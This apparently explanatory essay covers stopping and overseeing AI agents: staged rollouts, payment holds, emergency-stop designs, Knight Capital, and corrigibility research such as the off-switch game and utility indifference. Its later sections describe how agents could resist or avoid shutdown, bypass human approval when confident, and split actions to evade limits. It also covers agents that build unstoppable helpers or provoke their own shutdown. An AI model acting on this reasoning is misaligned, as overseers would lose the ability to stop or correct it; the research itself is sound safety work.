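CrowdStrike now sends new threat content to a small "canary" group first, then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each release it allows "bake-in time" to collect data on how the machines are running, then either promotes the update to the next ring or rolls it back. If the first group had contained 10,000 machines and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before promoting the July update, the update would have crashed no more than those 10,000.

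CrowdStrike customers can choose to receive content early, at general release, later still or not at all. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that they can lock their systems to a particular version, and that the sensor now detects repeated crashes and automatically switches the machine to safe mode. The automatic switch matters because a faulty update still harms the first ring of a staged release. Microsoft now requires partner security companies to release updates gradually, in rings and with monitoring, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

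A smaller first ring limits the harm but is also more likely to miss a fault. If a fault affects a fraction f of machines, the probability that it appears at least once among n randomly chosen machines is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The July fault would have shown up on almost any Windows machine with a recent sensor. But if a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a ring of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected machine, while a ring of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The ring must also resemble the wider group. The July update did not affect Mac or Linux machines, so a first ring of only those machines would have shown no problem.

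The same method suits an agent emailing 50,000 customers about a price change. It could send 200 emails and wait a day for complaints before sending the rest. The method works less well against payment fraud, because a fraudster who receives a small trial payment will not complain. The company would have to call the real supplier, on a number it already trusts, to ask whether the trial payment had arrived.

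### The best waiting time

A simple model shows how long a payment should wait. Let p be the probability that the payment is bad, L the loss if a bad payment goes out, and c the cost of each hour of delay. Let λ be the rate per hour at which people notice bad payments. If that rate is constant, the probability that nobody has noticed after T hours is exp(−λT), and the expected cost is:

cT + pL·exp(−λT)

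The first part is the cost of waiting and the second is the expected loss from a bad payment that nobody spots. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as it reduces the second part by more than it adds to the first. The best wait comes where the two rates of change are equal:

c = pLλ·exp(−λT), so T = ln(pLλ/c)/λ

If pLλ is no greater than c, even the first moment of waiting loses at least as much as it saves, so the best waiting time is zero.

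For the €40,000 invoice, take the illustrative values p = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and c = €10. Then pLλ/c is 20, and the best wait is ln(20)/0.5, or about 6 hours. Without a wait, the expected cost is €400. With it, the delay costs €60 and the remaining expected loss is €20, for a total of about €80.

The result depends heavily on how quickly somebody would notice:

| Average time to notice | λ per hour | Best wait | Expected cost |
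| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 2.2 hours | €27 |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 6 hours | €80 |
| 10 hours | 0.1 | 13.9 hours | €239 |
| 20 hours | 0.05 | 13.9 hours | €339 |
| 40 hours or more | 0.025 or less | None | €400 |

As detection gets slower, the best wait first grows and then falls to zero. If nobody is checking, λ is zero and waiting only adds delay. A company that introduces a hold on payments should therefore also decide who will examine them and what to look for.

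Errors in p have a limited effect on the best wait because the formula contains a logarithm. Suppose p is 20% instead of 1% because an invoice has a changed account number, which makes it far more suspicious than an ordinary one. The best wait only doubles, to about 12 hours. But the expected cost without a wait rises from €400 to €8,000, so skipping the wait becomes a much worse mistake.

The model's weakest assumption is that λ is constant. A payment that enters the queue at 6 p.m. and leaves at midnight has waited six hours, but nobody in the accounts department was working during that time. The company should count only the hours when somebody is working. The model also assumes that anyone who notices a bad payment can cancel it, and it leaves out the cost of cancelling good ones by mistake.

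### Urgent tasks

Some tasks cannot wait. If the €40,000 pays for a part that a stopped factory needs, and each hour of delay costs €200 or more, the formula gives a wait of zero. The company would then have to rely on checks it can finish immediately, such as a phone call to the supplier.

CrowdStrike's customers face this trade-off with every threat update. Meyers told the House hearing that customers can delay updates to their most critical systems, but those systems then lack the latest information about threats. CrowdStrike's settings allow a reasonable compromise, which is to send each update to test machines early and to critical ones later.

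Fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent, so an agent should not be able to shorten the wait just because someone asks by email. Evidence of the urgency should come from another source, such as the factory's manager. Actions that mainly prevent harm, such as freezing a hacked supplier's record, should usually have no waiting period.

### Agents that outpace their reviewers

An agent can queue actions faster than people can review them. Suppose it prepares 60 payments an hour and a reviewer can properly examine 20. With a six-hour hold, 360 payments are waiting at any time, and the reviewer can examine only 120 of them before their holds expire, so two-thirds go out without proper review. Extending the hold to 12 hours makes the queue longer but leaves that proportion unchanged.

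The company could hire more reviewers, slow the agent to 20 payments an hour, or hold only the riskiest third of payments. The last option is probably best for an accounts department, since most payments go to known accounts for expected amounts. It depends on ordinary code sorting the payments correctly, so the company should also review a random sample of those that skip the hold.

### Many small steps

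Limits on individual actions give people a reason to split a large action into small ones. With the illustrative inputs above, the best wait is zero for any payment of €2,000 or less. A fraudster who knew this could send 20 invoices for €2,000 each. None of the payments would wait, and the company could lose the same €40,000. An agent may also split up a task without any bad intention, for example by deleting a table one row at a time after the system refuses to delete the whole table.

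The limit should apply to a running total. If the company adds up everything it has recently paid to the same new account, the second invoice brings the total above €2,000 and has to wait. A fraudster can respond by using several accounts, so the company should also limit its combined payments to all new accounts. These totals must cover every agent that can pay from the company's bank account, because ten agents with a daily limit of €5,000 each can spend €50,000 a day. The totals must also be kept by a system the agents can't control.

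If the whole company shares one payment limit, a single faulty agent can use it up and block everyone else's legitimate payments. That seems acceptable for payments to unfamiliar accounts, because a member of staff can check what used up the limit and then raise it.

### When banks delay payments

British banks have had a legal power to delay suspicious payments since 30 October 2024. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) allows the payer's bank to hold a payment if it establishes reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day after receiving the order. It may hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the payer or others, and never beyond the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must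 normally tell the payer about the delay, the reasons and any information it needs.

These rules avoid the main weakness of waiting periods because the bank may wait only while it makes enquiries. The bank must also cover any charges and interest that the delay causes the payer, which discourages needless holds. *FG24/6*, guidance from the financial regulator (the FCA), explains how banks should use the power and covers delays to incoming payments.

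The power applies only to sterling payments within the UK, so it would not cover the €40,000 invoice. A sterling payment by a deceived agent might qualify if it counts as authorised, because the wording requires fraud by another person but does not require the fraudster to have deceived a human.

There is little evidence on what the power has achieved. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. It found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But banks had to start reimbursing most victims that month, and Frontier Economics considers that requirement a key cause. It excluded the delay law from its evaluation.

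Banks said they had strengthened several controls, including payment delays. One firm introduced a system to hold and release risky payments, along with new detection models, clearer warnings and other measures, and its losses were around 50% below its forecast. Nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the holds, and the forecast may have been too high.

Recovery figures are better evidence for delay, because sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims once the money had left. The burden on honest customers also seems modest so far. Frontier Economics found more friction for risky payments but limited evidence of wider harm, and the number of payments through the UK's fast payment system kept growing. In a Payment Systems Regulator survey (PSR, 2025), consumers were willing to accept slightly slower payments for safety.

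A four-business-day hold is short compared with the time some victims take to notice a fraud. Frontier Economics reports that people may take as long as 18 months on average to report an investment scam. In those cases the bank cannot just wait for the customer to have doubts, so its staff have to use the hold to persuade the customer that it is a scam, which bank employees call "breaking the spell".

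## How should a stop command work?

If a member of staff notices that the invoice looks wrong while the €40,000 payment is still on hold, they need a way to stop the payment, and perhaps the agent as well. Industrial machines have had emergency stops for decades, and their designers distinguish several kinds because cutting the power can itself injure somebody. The obvious design for an agent, one button that halts everything at once, could also cause harm.

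### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on. A motor manual from the manufacturer JVL reproduces the definitions from the European edition.

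According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm in a category 0 stop can leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still. Staying on the path is usually better for anyone standing beside the arm, but it requires a working controller. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault.

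Even a category 0 stop takes time, because heavy parts keep moving after the power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people not to enter the area while a machine coasts to a halt.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment, and must override all other functions in every operating mode, as JVL explains. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies, and wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's guide, reserves it for changes of operating mode.

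### The same stops for an agent

An agent's credentials, such as the API token that the PocketOS agent found, are the nearest thing it has to a power supply. Without valid credentials, a model can still generate text, but it cannot pay, delete or send anything through a service that checks them.

| Category | Machine | Agent | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Revoke the credentials at once | Someone may have hijacked the agent, or it is doing serious harm every second |
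| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Finish or cancel the current step, then revoke the credentials | The agent is making mistakes, and a half-finished step would do damage |
| 2 | Stop under control, keep the power on | Pause, keeping the credentials and the work so far | Somebody has a question or a change of plan, and nothing seems dangerous |

A category 1 stop needs a deadline. If the current step has not ended after, say, 30 seconds, the system should revoke the credentials anyway. Ordinary code should finish or cancel the step, because the agent may be the faulty part, just as the robot's controller may be.

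Pausing an agent preserves its work but leaves its credentials live, and an attacker who can send it messages may be able to resume it. The facts it relied on also go out of date while it waits. A company that suspects a fraudulent email shouldn't leave its accounts agent paused overnight with access to the bank.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a milder option called narrowing, in which the agent continues with fewer permissions. The accounts agent could lose permission to make payments but keep reading invoices and preparing drafts. This would often be the best response to a single suspicious invoice, since the other suppliers still expect to be paid.

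Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its access immediately. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. Staff should confirm that the old agent can no longer change the records before they start repairing them, or the agent may overwrite the repairs.

### What a stop has to reach

Tallam identifies seven points at which a control system could intervene in an agent's work: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, fills in the details of the call, commits the action, or receives the result, and when the system seals its record of the event. A stop that arrives after the commit has to rely on compensation.

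By the time somebody presses the button, the agent may have work in progress in several places:

- **The current step.** Interrupting the model's text does no harm, but a program that the agent has already started, such as a script that deletes old records, may keep running.
- **Requests already sent.** Closing the connection to a bank does not cancel a payment request that the bank has received. Somebody has to find out what the bank did with it.
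- **Queued jobs.** The program that sends payments from an outbox normally has its own credentials, so revoking the agent's has no effect on it. The stop must freeze the queue too, including automatic retries.
- **Subordinate agents.** An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, which may go on working after it has stopped.
- **Scheduled tasks.** If the agent has arranged to pay a batch of invoices at 9:00 tomorrow, the scheduler may start a new session with new credentials.

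The rule that an emergency stop overrides all other functions is useful for agents too, because a retry program or scheduler can otherwise undo the stop within minutes. Machine designers also have to ensure that resetting an emergency stop does not restart the machine by itself. Similarly, lifting a stop on an agent should not release the actions in its queue until someone has reviewed them.

Sending a stop message to every subordinate agent is unreliable. Suppose the accounts agent starts three others and each of those starts three more, making 13. If a message reaches each agent 99% of the time and failures are independent, it reaches all 13 only about 88% of the time. A better design puts the stop in a gate that every external action has to pass, so the company can block all 13 agents in one place.

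Tallam's architecture also limits what agents can pass on. Each agent may delegate only permissions that it holds, and only until its own permissions expire. The permissions available to the last agent in a chain are those that every link has in common:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is the set of unexpired permissions belonging to the person who started the task, and K₁ to Kₙ are the agents' sets of unexpired permissions, in order. ∩ means "what both sets contain". If a manager can read invoices, pay them and change bank details, but gives the accounts agent only the first two permissions, no subordinate agent can change bank details.

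However, this scheme has a gap when handling stops, because it uses the permissions each agent held when it delegated, even if the agent has since lost them. Suppose the accounts agent gives a subordinate permission to make payments until 16:00, and the company stops the accounts agent at 14:00. The subordinate could keep making payments for two more hours unless the system narrows its permissions too. Tallam has tested only the core decision-making program, which took a few microseconds per decision, and leaves testing the full system with real agents to later work.

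### Heartbeats

An ordinary stop command works only if it arrives. A heartbeat avoids this problem by letting the agent continue only while it receives a repeated signal. If the signals stop, the system goes into its safe state. Tallam's architecture has a slower version, in which every permission has an expiry time and a controller renews it at intervals for as long as the work should continue.

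The designer has to decide how many missed signals to tolerate. Suppose a controller sends a signal every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and the network randomly loses one signal in 100:

| How long each permission lasts | Missed signals that cause a stop | False stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 10 seconds | 1 | About 86 a day |
| Just over 20 seconds | 2 in a row | Almost one a day |
| Just over 30 seconds | 3 in a row | About one every four months |

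The last option looks best, but it lets an agent act for up to 30 seconds after the controller fails. An agent that makes one payment a second could make 30 more. Real networks also tend to lose several signals in a row when a connection drops for a minute, so false stops would be more common than in the table.

A gate outside the agent has to check whether the permission is still valid, because an agent stuck in a loop may never check for itself. The gate should also check that the permission will last until the action is finished. If releasing a payment takes 15 seconds and the permission has five seconds left, the gate should wait for the next signal before releasing the payment.

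The signal must also show more than that the controller is running, so the controller should not send it automatically at all hours. The company could make it depend on conditions such as a reviewer being on duty, the monitoring system working and the day's payments staying within their limit. As with commanded disarm, an attacker who blocks the signal can shut the system down.

### When it is safer to finish

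Before each take-off, pilots know a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, they can still stop on the runway. Above V1 they should normally continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop, and the aircraft can climb on its remaining power and come back to land. The main exception is a fault so serious that the aircraft might not fly. The crew needs to know V1 in advance because there isn't time to work it out during the take-off run.

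An agent's task can have similar stretches where stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Suppose a stop arrives after the bank has accepted the €40,000 payment but before the company's ledger shows it. If the stop also kills the program that updates the ledger, the invoice will still look unpaid, and a colleague may pay the €40,000 again. The system should finish the ledger entry and then stop.

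A long task can have several stretches during which stopping is unsafe, whereas an aircraft passes V1, the speed beyond which it can't safely abort, only once in a take-off. An agent that converts 20 customer databases to a new format, one at a time, can stop safely between any two of them but perhaps not in the middle of one. The best stop command would let the agent finish or reverse the current conversion and then prevent it from starting the next.

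### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. SMARS was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but the attempt to stop the losses shows how a repair can make things worse. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the company.

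Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades, without testing Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would no longer stop once it had filled an order.

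Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. Staging the installation did not expose the mistake, probably because the flagged orders did not begin to arrive until 1 August. The seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

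SMARS stayed connected to the market while Knight's staff looked for the cause. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The previous version was no longer safe to run, because new orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg on those servers too once the new code was gone.

Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million, but the SEC did not estimate how much of this came from the failed repair. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on a web engineering blog, warns against reading the SEC's order as an engineering post-mortem. The order is still good evidence for the narrower point that a rollback can leave a system in a more dangerous state.

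Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been a better first step. Customers' orders would have had to wait or go elsewhere, and SMARS normally accounted for at least 1% of trading in listed US shares. Knight would also have kept the unwanted positions it had already built up, but they would have stopped growing. By the end, they came to about $3.5 billion of net purchases and $3.15 billion of net short sales. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

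Human judgement would have been too slow for the first part of the accident. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, so it could presumably have built an automatic shutdown for SMARS.

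Knight also had an earlier chance to stop. From about 8:01 that morning, with the market due to open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

### A planned stop for each stage

What counts as safe therefore changes during a task, and each stage needs its own safe state, planned in advance. The table below assumes that the company wants a person to examine the €40,000 invoice before anything else happens:

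| Stage when the stop arrives | What the stop does | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | Closes the agent's session and sets the draft aside | The old account number, still in force, and an unpaid invoice |
| Validate | Cancels unfinished checks and marks the invoice as not approved | Any question that staff have already put to the supplier |
| Hold | Cancels the scheduled transfer, releases the €40,000 and withdraws the approval | A cancelled transfer in the bank's records |
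| Release: new number saved, payment not sent | Blocks the payment and restores the old number | Any payment that a colleague made to the new number in between |
| Release: payment sent, no reply from the bank | Freezes the supplier's entry, blocks retries and asks the bank what happened | Uncertainty about whether the €40,000 has gone |
| Release: payment accepted, email not sent | Completes the ledger entry, freezes the supplier's entry and holds back the email | €40,000 with the payee, or on its way |
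| Release: email sent | Completes any missing records and blocks further payments to the account | The money and the message, both out of the company's control |

The fifth row is the most awkward, because no command can put the company in a fully safe state until the company knows whether the bank has paid. Until then, staff should not pay again or record the invoice as paid.

The person who presses the button should not have to choose which stop to use. They may know only that something looks wrong, and Knight's experience suggests that people diagnosing a fault under pressure can choose badly. The system should keep its own record of the stage, which the agent cannot access, and use it to select the planned stop automatically. The company should also rehearse a stop at every stage with test payments, because staff will use the stops during release least often but most need them to work.

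### Changing the task while the agent works

Often the user doesn't want to abandon the task, only to change it. In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues proposed a design in which the agent keeps working while the user can send new instructions at any time. The system checks for them after each event, then follows a rule called earliest-conflict rollback:

1. Go through the agent's completed actions in order and find the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instructions.
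2. Return the agent to the point just before that action.
3. Reverse or compensate for everything it did after that point, as far as possible.
4. Plan the rest of the task again.

If the first conflict is at action b, the agent goes back to k = b − 1. Zhai and colleagues prove that this choice of k minimises the combined cost of compensation and discarded work. A later restart point would leave the conflicting action in place, and an earlier one would mean reversing and discarding more. The proof assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new instructions, and that neither cost ever falls as the agent goes further back.

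The theorem compares restart points, but it doesn't cover reversing only the conflicting action. Suppose an agent books a hotel, then a flight, then a hire car, and the user asks for a different hotel. The rule cancels all three bookings, although the flight and the car may still suit the new plan. Cancelling only the hotel would avoid having to rebook the other two, if the system can tell that they don't depend on it.

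The researchers tested the rule with simulated tools on three kinds of task: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and another DeepSeek model scored how well each result matched the new instructions, from 1 to 5. Each method had 144 runs:

| Method | Average score | Completed actions discarded per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
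| Reverse everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Add the new instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Rollback scored about as well as a full restart, with no statistically significant difference. The restart discarded 14.6 times as much work, but rollback used more tokens per run, about 137,000 compared with 117,000.

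The set-up also favoured the rule. The new instructions always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so there was normally only one action to reverse. Separate simulations without a real language model varied the timing. When the instructions changed after all the hard-to-reverse actions, rollback discarded an average of 2.10 actions, compared with 7.67 for a restart.

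The benefit also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08) and worse than restarting (2.48). With GPT-4o-mini, rollback beat ignoring the change by only 0.03 points. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to weaker models' difficulty replanning after a rollback. Stronger models may do better, but a company should test its own agent before relying on mid-task changes. For a payment, it is probably safer to cancel the approved request and make a new one, with new checks, than to let the agent revise the approved one.

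### Who must be able to stop an AI system?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state condition is valuable because it rules out a button that leaves a payment half recorded. The article does not define the safe state, so designers must define it for each system.

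These obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms this date. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, the obligations begin on 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the company would have to provide a proper stop on its own initiative.

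Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called for a way to stop every advanced model that a company deploys. In a post on 10 October 2026, he compared this to an emergency brake and wrote that an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), he wants companies to treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. The controls on what a model can reach and do should therefore sit outside the model.

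Nadella also wants companies to separate the model from the software that runs its work. A company can then cut off the model at any moment, even halfway through a payment, provided that ordinary code outside the model completes the ledger entry and holds back the email. This largely removes the apparent conflict between "always" and the lesson of V1, that stopping a task can sometimes do harm.

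## Will an agent accept being stopped?

A fuze has no goals, so it has no reason to stay armed. An agent trained to finish tasks may have a reason to avoid being stopped, even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish a task once stopped. A company can revoke an agent's credentials whether or not the agent cooperates, but a capable agent that resisted might find a way to keep acting that the company had not blocked. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build agents that have no reason to resist.

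### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It wants to produce as much value for the human as possible, but it is unsure what U is. It has three choices:

- **Act without asking.** This is worth E[U], the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.
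- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Propose the action and let the human decide.** A perfectly informed human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, deferring to this human is worth at least as much as the better of the other two choices, which is worth max(E[U], 0).

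Suppose that the action is paying an invoice. The agent thinks that paying is worth +10 with probability 0.8, because the invoice is probably genuine, and −20 with probability 0.2:

- **Act:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Defer:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the human blocks the bad payments, so the agent has a reason to keep its off switch working. It would have no such reason to accept random shutdowns, like those caused by lightning, because they are as likely to block a good payment as a bad one.

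### Human mistakes and overconfident agents

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the invoice is good or bad, deferring is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. Acting becomes the better choice once e exceeds one third. The more confident the agent is that the payment is good, the fewer mistakes it takes:

| Probability that the payment is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which acting is better |
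| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by asking a human who never makes mistakes, and it does better to bypass one who sometimes does. Bypassing the human is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But an agent can be certain and wrong, like the Claude models that mistook real systems for a simulation.

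Approving bad payments and blocking good ones affect the agent differently. If a manager approves every payment, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting, so the agent gains nothing from asking but has no reason to avoid it. A manager who blocks good payments does give the agent a reason to avoid asking. Suppose a manager catches 13.6% of bad payments, the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding experiment. If that manager also blocks more than about 7% of good payments, the agent in this example does better by acting without asking.

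For an agent whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for how much it gains by deferring:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the agent's beliefs about U. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess, and π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of approving an action rises with the action's value. The first term is what the agent gains because the human's decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. If Δ is negative, the agent prefers not to ask.

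Designers can't solve this by exaggerating the agent's uncertainty. In the researchers' simulations, doing so strengthened the agent's reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence.

The game also leaves out other sources of information. An agent that could investigate an invoice itself might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide whether to pay.

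### When the agent is wrong about what people value

The result also depends on the agent correctly modeling how its actions affect people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a person wants by observing them.

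In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, and the agent has to infer it from the human's orders. But one agent in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. This agent is uncertain about θ but doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. It expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, and since both are better than 1, no order can change its choice.

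In 5% of cases, the faulty agent faces a θ of 1 and the human loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the human's average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

An off switch does not help if a faulty agent can choose whether to obey it, because the agent still expects to gain by continuing. Carey then considered an agent with a hard-coded shutdown. The human first orders the safe action. A sound agent obeys, for a result of 1. A faulty one starts the risky action, and the human shuts it down before any harm occurs, for a result of 0. The average result rises to 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal while avoiding the switch, it does so, and the average is negative again.

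Carey argues that a shutdown should succeed as long as one small, verified module works, even if the agent's model of human values is wrong. A payment gate outside the agent could be such a module, but only if every payment must pass through it.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent may also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

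Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own behaviour, not as something that happens in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods keep an estimate, Q, of the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

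- **Q-learning:** r + γ × (the highest Q of any action available next)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × (the Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and going outside earns no immediate reward. Once outside, the robot can carry a box, which is worth 1, or stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning's target for going outside is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, even on wet days when the person forces the robot to stop, because carrying a box was still the best action. Sarsa's target is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages 0.45 if half the days are wet. If staying inside to sort boxes is worth 0.6, the robot using Q-learning goes out and the one using Sarsa stays in.

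Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, it should update its estimate with an action the robot's own policy would have chosen, instead of the one the person imposed.

The guarantee requires the button to fail sometimes during learning, though less and less often. Both methods need the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, and constant interruptions could prevent that. Under one schedule that the proof allows, a press works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. Those failure rates might be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent with access to a bank account.

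Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that adjust an agent's policy directly can have the same property. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the result may not carry over to today's agents. Planned interruptions may need a different solution, because an agent should prepare for a shutdown it knows is coming, for example by finishing a ledger entry.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

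Another approach is to compensate the agent for being shut down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, creates other agents only if they also obey the button, and otherwise does its job.

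The size of the payment matters. If finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If being shut down is worth 15, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making the agent indifferent between the two outcomes. In Soares and colleagues' version, an agent whose button has been pressed receives:

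U_S + E[U_N if not pressed] − E[U_S if pressed]

U_N is the value the agent gets from its normal task, and U_S is a score for shutting down properly. The two added terms make the agent's expected value the same whether or not somebody presses the button. The agent shuts down when told to, and it won't give up any expected value from its normal task to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues found two serious problems.

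The agent has no reason to make its helpers stoppable. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the stop button takes even a moment longer, it will leave the stop function out, because the compensation it receives offsets its loss from a poor shutdown. An accounts agent might do the same when it writes a script to send payments overnight.

The agent may also arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose its normal task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the average value without a press would be 10. The compensating reward gives the agent that same average when the arm presses the button, so building the arm raises the agent's expected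 value from 5 to 10, although it doesn't affect the coin.

This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that couldn't reach its own button might do damage after every disappointment to get somebody to press it. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this. They were less hopeful about the helpers, because the compensation that causes the problem is central to the method.

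The effect of the reward can also be fragile. In Carey's version, the agent receives the reward only once it reaches a point where somebody can shut it down. It accepts shutdown if avoiding that point would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids the point if doing so would bring even a trivial gain.

### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference between some outcomes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises this idea. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. One assumption is that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button.

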